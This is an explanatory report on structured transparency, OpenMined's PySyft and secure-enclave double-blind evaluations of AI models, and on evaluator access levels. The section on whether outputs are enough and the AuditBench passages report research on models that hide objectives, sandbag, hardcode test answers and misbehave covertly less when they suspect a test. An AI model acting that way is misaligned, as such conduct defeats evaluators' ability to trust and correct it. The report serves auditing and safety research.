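# OpenMined and structured transparency: verifying AI models without exposing weights or test questions

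## Deciding who may learn what: the structured transparency framework

Structured transparency is an approach to sharing sensitive information. The parties first agree on who may learn what, when they may learn it and what they may do with it, and then use software, hardware and contracts to enforce those terms. Researchers proposed it in 2020 for medical research, public health and similar uses of personal data. Several of them have since worked on how outsiders can test a company's AI model when each side has information it wants to keep private from the other.

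In 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran a test of this kind on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI is a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it makes no sense for companies to assess their own safety. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that AVERI's prompts tested how the model handled subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before.

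If AVERI had typed the prompts into Google's ordinary interface, Google would have received them as plain text, and they could have ended up in training data. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's own account, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare this to a student seeing the exam in advance. Xu and colleagues (2024), whom Trask, Messing and colleagues cite, found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested. A deliberate leak would do more damage to a safety test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knows the questions could train a model to behave safely only on those questions, or to perform below its ability on them.

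Google could instead have given AVERI the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run and modify the model, and Google would have had no way to get the copy back. Developers guard weights because they are trade secrets and because a stolen model could be used for dangerous purposes. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this as a dilemma in which one side has to carry the risk. The usual compromise is a contract and a promise not to log the prompts. Google says this has long kept outside prompts confidential, but the evaluator has to take the developer's word for it.

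OpenMined, whose software ran the test, is a non-profit founded in 2017. It makes PySyft, an open-source program for submitting, approving and running code on data or models that the code's author cannot see. The Sloan Foundation's grant record *Open Collective Foundation* (2021) describes OpenMined as an online community of nearly 12,000 members. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues' *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) set out the framework. Its first author, Andrew Trask, is OpenMined's creator and executive director. The paper grew out of about two years of discussion between OpenMined and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then in Oxford. Eric Drexler, better known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed the name. Ben Garfinkel, a co-author, had raised part of the idea in a 2018 talk, asking whether surveillance could provide more security without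 further reducing privacy.

### Information flows and what gets in their way

The 2020 paper defines structured transparency as the goal of enabling productive uses of information without also enabling misuse. The goal draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that people care less about restricting information than about whether it flows appropriately for the setting. Patients, for example, tell doctors things they would not want their employers to hear.

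The paper distinguishes three kinds of information flow. In a messaging flow, one party passes information to another, as in a letter. In a service provider flow, a party sends information and gets back something computed from it. For example, a household might send its meter readings to a company and receive advice on saving energy. An aggregation flow combines many people's information into one result, such as a census table. Service providers and aggregators have traditionally had to see every input. A model test has two secret inputs, one side's model weights and the other side's test questions, and there is often no third party that both sides would trust with them.

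Three problems can prevent a well-behaved flow. The first is copying. Once a hospital has sent a dataset to a researcher, it can no longer control what the researcher does with it. The second is bundling. A barman needs to know only whether a customer is old enough to drink, but a driving licence also shows a name and address, and the date of birth would prove nothing if it were cut out of the card. The third is recursive oversight, which arises when the parties bring in a watchdog. A tax auditor has to read the accounts in detail to find fraud, and so becomes another person who could misuse them.

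The same problems arise with AI models. Weights are easy to copy, and sharing them reveals far more than an evaluator needs to answer its question. If a laboratory held both the weights and the prompts, someone would have to oversee that laboratory too. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds an edit problem, in which someone who receives an audited model cannot tell whether its owner changed it after the audit.

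### The five components

The framework splits the enforcement of a flow into five parts, and matches each with tools known collectively as privacy-enhancing technologies.

**Input privacy** means that a party can process information without being able to read it. Several tools provide it:

- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer, which only the holder of the key can open. It demands heavy computation even for simple tasks.
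- Secure multi-party computation splits each secret into random-looking pieces and spreads them among the participants, who compute on the pieces and combine only the result. The textbook case is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing a bank balance. It needs less computation than homomorphic encryption but many more messages.
- Federated learning sends the model to the places where the data sit and brings back only what it learned there.
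- A secure enclave is a protected slice of processor and memory, as Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes it, inside which data can be decrypted and processed out of the operator's sight. Its secrecy depends on the hardware as well as on mathematics.

**Output privacy** means that whoever receives the result cannot work backwards from it to learn more about the inputs. Encryption alone does not achieve this. Anyone who sees a department's average pay before and after one colleague leaves can, knowing the headcount, calculate that colleague's salary. Differential privacy blocks such inferences by adding random noise to the answer. Formally, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

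P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, including one person's data can make any given answer at most about 11 per cent more likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but noisier answers.

**Input verification** lets a party check that the information entering a flow comes from a trusted source or has a stated property. A digital signature verifies the source, because only the holder of a private key can produce it and anyone can check it against the matching public key. Public-key infrastructure ties these keys to named people or organisations. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so a customer could prove to the barman that she is over eighteen without giving her date of birth.

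**Output verification** lets a party check properties of the computation, especially that the agreed program produced the result. Zero-knowledge proofs can do this for some computations. An enclave can also do it through attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of which software is running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies attestation to AI safety benchmarks.

**Flow governance** guarantees everyone with a legitimate stake in an information flow that it will be used only as intended. It determines who may change the rules. An older equivalent is a safe-deposit box that opens only with several keys, and multi-party computation can reproduce this by giving each participant a share of control. Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* lists other controls a governing group might set: a limit on the number of queries, a filter on which queries the system will answer, a time window for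 access, and permissions that overseers can revoke.

### The five components in the Gemini test

Input privacy means that Google must not learn the prompts and AVERI must not learn the weights, the two secrets that created the problem. Both therefore went in encrypted form to an enclave on Google's cloud. Without input privacy, one side would have to reveal its secret to the other.

The answers also needed protection, because a reply about nerve agents reveals most of the question. OpenMined reports that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI decrypted the responses, and its own staff graded them. Google has to limit what the evaluation code can return as a result, because encrypting the weights would be pointless if the code could output them.

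AVERI also needs proof that the weights in the enclave are those of the model the public uses, since a developer could load a more cautious variant for the test. Singh and colleagues (2025), also cited in *Double Blind Evals*, showed that one leading laboratory did something similar when it tried 27 private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and published the best scorer. Bluemke and colleagues include proving which version an evaluator tested among the uses of input verification. The Gemini test seems weak on this point, because Trask, Messing and colleagues describe in detail how the parties check the enclave's software but describe no step that confirms that the weights are those of the public model.

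Output verification has to show AVERI that its prompts ran on the model. Otherwise the enclave could return canned refusals, and an evaluator who cannot see inside could not tell. Google also benefits from this proof, because a bad score caused by a faulty program would embarrass it unfairly.

For governance, the enclave runs a program only after both parties have approved it, and they decide together who receives the result. The party that rents the machine has only one extra power, which is to switch it off. Without joint approval, either party could wait until the other had loaded its secret and then submit a program that exports that secret.

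### Can small actors audit what they cannot see?

Bluemke and colleagues' boldest claim for the framework is that "small actors can audit information to which they do not themselves have access". This would solve the recursive oversight problem, since auditors who never see the information cannot leak it. Trask (2023) went further in *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, telling senators that an outside researcher can now ask "virtually any statistical question" about an internal AI system without learning anything else. He compared this to a sniffer dog, which finds drugs without anyone emptying the bag. In his view, the remaining task is to decide which questions should be answered.

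The 2020 paper is conceptual. It gives reasons to think this is possible but does not demonstrate it. Its examples are research data, household energy use and credit scoring. In the credit scoring example, outside auditors check a bank's algorithm for fairness while the algorithm stays secret. OpenMined's early software fell short of that. *Syft 0.5* (2021) describes a two-party exchange in which the party receiving a model's predictions could not check the model directly and relied on the credibility of whoever had vouched for its owner. By 2023 OpenMined had worked with LinkedIn, Dailymotion and Twitter to open their recommender systems to outside researchers, though Trask conceded that the technology was not yet widely used.

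The Gemini test is better evidence, because both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI, a small organisation, examined a model it could not see, but it could not check everything. Google's engineers found it too hard to strip proprietary components out of the code that runs the model, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor restrict to an approved list of operations. The millionaires, by contrast, can read the whole program before they enter their balances. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the company being tested helped vouch for the test. Trask, Messing and colleagues disclose both limitations. Most of them work for Google or OpenMined, and Trask lists both affiliations.

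The promise is also narrower than it appears. Joint approval gives the company a veto, so a small actor can audit only what the company agrees to have audited. The technology removes one good reason to refuse, the fear of leaks, but the company can still refuse for other reasons. Trask's claim also concerns statistical questions, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who wants to know why a model gave one particular dangerous answer. He admits, too, that differential privacy works poorly when a platform has very few users to hide among.

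More generally, the framework's developers regard the copy problem as unsolvable. A party can avoid releasing a secret but cannot call back what it has released, so AVERI can keep every response it decrypted. Drexler adds that larger systems are more complex, with more ways to fail and more points to attack. The 2020 paper also calls the tools morally agnostic. A company could train an algorithm on people's browsing under perfect encryption, satisfy differential privacy, and still use what it learned to manipulate them.

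The authors don't settle who an "ideal" flow should be ideal for. The people who design the rules may want something quite different from what the people affected by them want. In the Gemini test, the evaluator and the company wrote the rules, and both kept their secrets. *Double Blind Evals* doesn't report a safety score for the model, so public readers learn that the test took place but not how Gemini did.

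## Choosing how much access an outside evaluator gets

An evaluator that can only send prompts to a model learns different things from one that can examine its activations, the numbers the model computes while turning a prompt into a reply. The developer usually decides which kind of access to allow, and its options developed from how companies sell AI over the internet.

### Structured access

When OpenAI built its language model GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and let approved users access the model through the cloud. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) turned this practice into a general approach. Most earlier debate about releasing AI had concerned which information to publish. Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, pointed out that a model is a tool as well as a file, so a developer can let people use it through a channel the developer runs, without giving them the file.

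The developer must then restrict how people use the model, either through the model's design or through rules about who may use it and for what. It must also stop people from modifying the model or building their own version, because anyone who can retrain a model can remove its restrictions. Withholding part of the information does not achieve this. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online had the full chatbot, and the rest got no text.

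Cloud services suit both jobs because users have no copy to alter, and the developer can monitor them, cap their queries, block rule-breakers and withdraw a capability that proves dangerous. Shevlane lists ways to protect a copy that runs on the user's own computer, such as adding extra weights that make the model fail if anyone changes it, but he expects these to be less secure.

He proposed two arrangements for outside researchers. A researcher could upload a tool that analyses the model's internals, and the developer would run it and send back the results. Or the developer could open a deeper interface to trusted researchers who agree not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. He left open how deep this interface could go, including whether researchers could study single neurons or only whole layers. He also suggested that governments could require developers to provide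 a minimum level of such access, partly to answer the complaint that his approach concentrates power in developers.

Shevlane contrasts structured access, which governs what people can do with a system, with structured transparency, which governs what they can know about it. For evaluators, the more practical difference is that structured access protects the developer's model and leaves the developer in charge. The developer enforces its rules by monitoring how people use the model, so it can read the evaluator's questions, and it can end the access at any time. Shevlane noted that monitoring could respect users' privacy but left the method to later work.

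Preventing imitation has proved harder. Anyone can use distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, without access to its weights. Shevlane suggested a quota on queries as a defence. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of evading such defences on a large scale. According to their joint advisory (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, since at least late 2024. They allegedly spread requests over cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, which a quota on each account does little to prevent. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but object to its scale and to the breaches of terms of use. China dismissed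 the claims (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

The accusers have a stake in this, but if their account is even partly correct, a public interface protects the weights much better than the model's abilities. Their account also weakens one reason for keeping evaluators out, because a developer worried about what an evaluator might extract from a few thousand replies already sells far more text to strangers. The worry is more reasonable for deeper access, which strangers cannot buy.

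### From a public interface to a copy of the weights

In black-box access, an evaluator tests a model as any customer can, by sending prompts through its public interface, or API, and reading the replies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit. It gives direct evidence about the system, works whatever is inside the model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. However, it shows only how the finished product answers the prompts that were tried. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that safety filters can hide the underlying model's capabilities, and that limits on query rates may leave too few answers for sound statistics. The developer also receives every test question, and the evaluator gets only text that any customer could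 buy.

A deeper API can offer the model before release, a version without safety training, a switch for the filters, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It may also let the evaluator fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can bring out abilities that safety training has only suppressed. The API can also return probabilities, which greatly reduce the sampling needed. If a model gives a particular dangerous reply with probability p, the chance of missing it in n tries is (1 − p)^n, so at p = 0.001 an evaluator needs about 3,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the API reports the probability of every token in that reply, the evaluator can calculate p in a single pass. But this level of access also carries more risk. Probabilities can reveal the model's size and architecture,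 notes on how to defeat the filters would help an attacker, and a dishonest evaluator could use the version without safety training in a cyberattack.

At the next level of access, the evaluator runs code on the weights remotely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls this de facto white-box access, because the evaluator can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights. In one version, which OpenMined proposed, the evaluator writes and debugs its code on a mock model, then submits it to run on the real one. With this access, the evaluator can look for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) explains that such triggers can show up in the gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input or weight. The evaluator can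 also test whether the model represents a given concept internally, or push its activations in a chosen direction and see how its behaviour changes. The evaluator learns only what the returned results reveal about the model. The developer can see from the code what the evaluator is looking for, unless an enclave or something similar hides the code.

Evaluators who work on site can check things outside the model, such as training data, security practices and how staff respond to a warning. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, argues for such access because a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before its release. In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell still said on-site evaluation was the preferred format but was not currently feasible. By September 2026, according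 to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies had committed to giving outsiders employee-like access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that such evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

The first arrangements are narrower. In November 2026 Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, with scoped access. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with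 Apollo and three other assessors, but judged that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had pledged in September. Evaluators who work on site remember what they see, and Charnock and colleagues worry that those who visit several companies could carry know-how between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

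An evaluator with a copy of the weights can run every test on the model itself, for as long as it likes, without anyone else reading its questions. But if the weights leak, nobody can reverse the leak. The weights also don't show how the company monitors its own systems, so an on-site team can check some claims that an evaluator with only the weights cannot.

Deep access is also of little use if evaluators have too little time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and treats 20 business days as enough for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they don't have time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. They report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet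 4.5.

### Are a model's outputs enough?

In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated and made the best-known case against it. Their central argument is that testing a finite number of prompts can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there are none, and there are far too many possible prompts to test them all.

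One example is an auditor who suspects a model of pandering to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably does not hold the information it would need to pander. Gradients also let auditors search systematically for harmful prompts, many of which look like gibberish that no human tester would think to type.

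Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques but did not test auditors against each other. Later experiments have given less clear results. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated without knowing the secret, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and people who know the answer cannot play again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, describes a UK AI Security Institute game in which auditors looked for models that hid their abilities. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could train the models.

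Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could run the game thousands of times. They prepared 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the versions not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

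| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that gives the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |

None of these tools uses the model's internals. On the versions that were easiest to audit, the tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On versions with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Almost nothing worked on the hardest group, where no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

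This counts against any simple claim that evaluators find more with white-box access. It doesn't show that a public interface is enough, since the best tools need control over the format of the model's input, which requires the deeper API rather than an ordinary chat window. The agent was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use their tools better. None of the tools trained the audited model further, although further training had helped the auditors in the British game.

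A newer argument for deeper access is that a model will look safer than it is if it behaves better when it detects signs of a test. Hiding the questions from the developer does not help, because the model still receives them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, reports an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers edited the model's reasoning. When they removed passages about possibly being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, so the unedited test had shown little more than half as much misbehaviour. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

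Reading the chain of thought catches only some of this. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview wrote down a suspicion of being tested 0.8 per cent of the time, while its activations showed signs of an unwritten suspicion 6.5 per cent of the time. Apollo concludes that evaluators need activations as well as raw reasoning, and should get whatever access the company's internal testers have. Apollo's own work would benefit from that rule, but its evidence fits the conclusion, since evaluators need a deeper API to edit a model's reasoning and access to its activations to detect what it doesn't write down.

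### Computing on weights without seeing them

Developers have good reasons to keep weights secret, but evaluators can still go beyond black-box testing by running computations on weights they never see. This is why Casper and colleagues include de facto white-box access among their proposals. The Gemini test judged only outputs, but an enclave can in principle also run an analysis of activations. Charnock and colleagues see promise in enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, though they expect that both must become more efficient and less burdensome before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

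The weak point is the results that come back, the problem that the 2020 framework calls output privacy. In simplified form, one layer of a model multiplies a list of activations x by a matrix of weights W and passes on y = Wx. Suppose x has n entries and an evaluator may read both x and y for n independent inputs. It can set these out as the columns of two matrices, X and Y, and solve for the weights:

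W = YX⁻¹

The evaluator then has that layer's weights, even though nobody shared them. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction, but add that sharing a small subset of the real weights would probably do little harm. So a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a model.

An evaluator who sees a language model's output probabilities can similarly work out the model's internal width, which developers often keep secret. In its last step, the model multiplies a list of d numbers, where d is the width, by a matrix to get a score for each of the many thousands of tokens that could come next. However many prompts the evaluator sends, the lists of scores vary in only d independent directions, so counting those directions gives the width.

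Returning less information to the evaluator helps protect the model, up to a point. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a report of a few kilobytes cannot contain a copy, but it can easily contain the model's width, which is a single number. Some checks need very little output, such as the test for political pandering, which has to return only the classifier's accuracy. Exploratory work is harder to restrict because a researcher who does not yet know what is wrong wants to look around. The *AuditBench* experiments suggest a partial solution. The raw output of the white-box tools was too long and noisy for the agent to use, so Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter it first. A developer could run such filters where the weights are stored and release only the filtered output.

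Someone still has to decide which results can be released. If the developer decides alone, it can block an embarrassing question by calling it a security risk. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which developers can object to particular requests and have the dispute adjudicated.

### From access to assurance

AVERI proposes grading audits by how far outsiders can rely on them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the peak of current practice. They want the most advanced companies to reach the second soon, where auditors would see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out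 any deception large enough to matter. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

On this scale, an auditor with a full copy of the weights could still provide little assurance if it had to trust the company's claim that it was using those weights. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to expire when its assumptions stop holding, since a change to the model can make an audit misleading within days. For material too sensitive to hand over, they suggest letting a few auditors read it on site or having an AI summarise it.

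They call for auditors to disclose their financial ties. No single donor provides most of AVERI's funding, according to Brundage, though Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all offered it credits for using their models. The advocates of deeper access are also less independent of one another than they look, because Stephen Casper co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* as well as the papers from Charnock and colleagues and from GovAI.

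*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, states its position in its title, and the *AuditBench* runs illustrate it. When one tool pushed the models' activations towards honesty, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. Another tool picked out features about programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests by hardcoding the expected answers. This was the right clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

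## Running a test in which neither side sees the other's secrets

OpenMined's software first addressed cases where only one side has something to hide, which are easier than the Gemini test. For example, a video platform may hold a private log of what its users watched, while an outside researcher's question about that log is public.

### When only the owner has a secret

The owner installs a PySyft server on its own cloud account and loads the real dataset and a mock asset, which is made-up data with the same structure. The researcher writes ordinary Python code, tests it on the mock data and submits it. Someone at the company reads the code and approves it, refuses it or asks for changes. After approval, the server runs the code on the real data, and the researcher receives only the result.

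OpenMined's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, an entry in the British government's catalogue of AI assurance techniques, compares this approach with other kinds of audit. An auditor with a copy of a model needs computers to run it, and the copy may no longer match the product. An auditor on site is limited by the company's rules and resources. If the company builds a special interface for audits, it decides which questions the interface supports and can reject others as too costly. PySyft lets the auditor propose anything that can be written in Python.

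An early use came from the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments and technology companies. It formed after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook. Members wanted to know whether recommendation algorithms push people towards extremist content. By November 2023, four outside researchers had used PySyft to query logs of user activity at Dailymotion and LinkedIn. Each company set a privacy budget, which limits how much all the answers together can reveal about any one person. Each answer uses some of the budget, an amount written as ε. In the simplest accounting these amounts add up, so a budget of 1 allows ten answers at ε = 0.1.

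*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes one of the Dailymotion studies. The data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Suggestive videos are a very different subject from terrorism, and Dailymotion had to approve the research question before the researchers could study it.

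The non-profit research group EleutherAI worked with OpenMined to apply the same procedure to a language model's training data. It hosted more than 200,000 documents, mostly web text, and added a private collection from the UK AI Safety Institute with many references to three microbes. The microbes, a soil bacterium and the viruses influenza and RSV, were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. The evaluator searched for them with a standard method called TF-IDF, which gives a high score to a document that often uses a word few other documents contain. In its usual form, for a collection of N documents of which n contain the word,

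score = (number of times the word occurs in the document) × log(N / n).

The search worked fairly well for the bacterium. Of the documents it flagged, 79 per cent were relevant, and it found 79 per cent of the relevant ones. For influenza, only 21 per cent of the flagged documents were relevant, and the search missed 43 per cent of the relevant ones. EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 flagged documents and released only a summary to the evaluator.

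EleutherAI could calculate these figures because it already knew which documents contained the material. In a real audit, an evaluator whose search finds nothing cannot easily tell whether the dataset is clean or the search was bad. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure how well their methods work beforehand.

The procedure also requires the evaluator to trust the owner, who reads the submitted code and any test questions in it. The evaluator cannot tell whether the owner ran the code on the promised data, a problem that EleutherAI left to future work.

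### What an enclave encrypts and what the chip signs

Trask, Messing and colleagues start from the risk that a dishonest cloud company could read a customer's data during a computation, or run a different program from the one requested and send back false results. A secure enclave is meant to prevent both.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. To keep data secret, the chip creates a separate key each time the enclave starts, encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk, so a technician who opened the machine should find only scrambled data.

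Attestation guards against a false program. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip signs a report containing these hashes. Whoever requests the report supplies a random number that must appear in it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at start-up. The user encrypts the data with that key, so only that enclave can read them.

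A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore call for reproducible builds, meaning that anyone can compile the published source code and get the same file with the same hash. Participants can do this themselves or leave it to an auditor. If someone has swapped the software, one honest person can expose it by publishing the mismatch.

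The chip's firmware is closed-source, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for it. Every customer gets the same firmware, though, which makes it hard to use against a particular one. The firmware is part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. The trusted computing base also includes the operating system, which has no keyboard, screen or remote login in an enclave, because an administrator who could log in could change the program after the chip had certified it.

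So far this protects one customer from the cloud company, but in a model test, two customers share the machine and need protection from each other. The two millionaires can get that protection from an enclave. One of them rents it and loads a short, published program that accepts two bank balances, announces who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program and compare its hash with the one the chip signed. If the hashes match, both send in their balances. Even the millionaire who rented the machine can't see the other's balance, because no other program can read the numbers.

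### When the code is secret too

A model's developer cannot simply publish its program as the millionaires do, because its inference code, which turns weights and a prompt into a reply, contains trade secrets. An evaluator may also want to hide how it grades. But if AVERI approved code it had not read, that code might copy AVERI's prompts to Google.

Trask, Messing and colleagues propose a way round this. Any program consists of functions built from smaller functions, down to pieces too basic to be anyone's secret, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Open-source libraries such as PyTorch and JAX provide these pieces and make clear which of them use the network. The developer can therefore show most of its code and black out the rest, provided that the hidden part calls only functions from a list of those that can't send data out of the enclave or write it somewhere from which it could leave.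 OpenMined's tool syft-restrict checks this when the developer submits the code. The evaluator can hide part of its own code under the same rule, with a list that also excludes functions that could leak the model.

The list controls where data can go but not what the hidden code calculates. Using only permitted arithmetic, a developer could build a filter that detects hazardous prompts and makes the model more cautious with them. An evaluator could encode a few facts about the weights in what looks like an ordinary score. Both sides therefore still need to limit the output and read the visible code closely. Google could not apply the method to all of Gemini's code.

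### The seven steps

The full procedure leaves the parties something to decide at each step:

1. The developer gathers its weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers its questions and grading code. They decide what to test and whether to go ahead.
2. They decide who will rent the enclave. That party starts it with PySyft installed.
3. Each party asks the enclave for the signed hashes and decides whether it trusts the software.
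4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the test. If the model uses a standard interface, they can just name it.
5. Each party uploads its code and its secret. It decides which parts of the code to black out, and the parties settle who will receive the result.
6. Each party reads the other's visible code, along with confirmation that the hidden parts call only listed functions, and approves or refuses it.
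7. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whoever they chose.

The secrets enter the enclave at step 5, before anyone has approved the code at step 6. This is safe only if the enclave will not run code without both approvals. The check at step 3 is therefore the most important one, because neither party can take its secret back once it is in the enclave.

### The 2024 trial

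OpenMined first tried this across two organisations in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (2024), Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a rehearsal that used no real secrets. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential data. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support this kind of protection.

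The researcher wrote the test using mock assets and attached rules about its inputs, outputs and the conditions for running it. Staff at both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and a shared log let them check every action. Anthropic could read the evaluation code and the researcher could see the model's architecture, so the trial tested secrecy only for the questions and the weights.

With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. People spent about 96 per cent of that time reaching agreement, and the machines took the remaining 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the assets, run the test and deliver the result. Beers and Toner say more loosely that running the evaluation took under two hours.

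This percentage would probably be lower in a larger test, since five rows require very little computing. But it leaves out the time each organisation needed to get permission for the trial, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list as one of their measures but give no figure for. Two years later, Trask, Messing and colleagues still named legal agreements and code review, not computing, as the main bottleneck. Participants in the 2024 call had asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser, because the software showed them too much technical detail.

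Beers and Toner concluded that the basic research problems were solved and that larger models would need only engineering work. Their employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was an early supporter of PySyft, according to OpenMined. The team that ran the trial was more cautious. When many chips work on one model, the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model, and the team listed this as a problem researchers still had to address.

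### The 2026 pilots on Gemini

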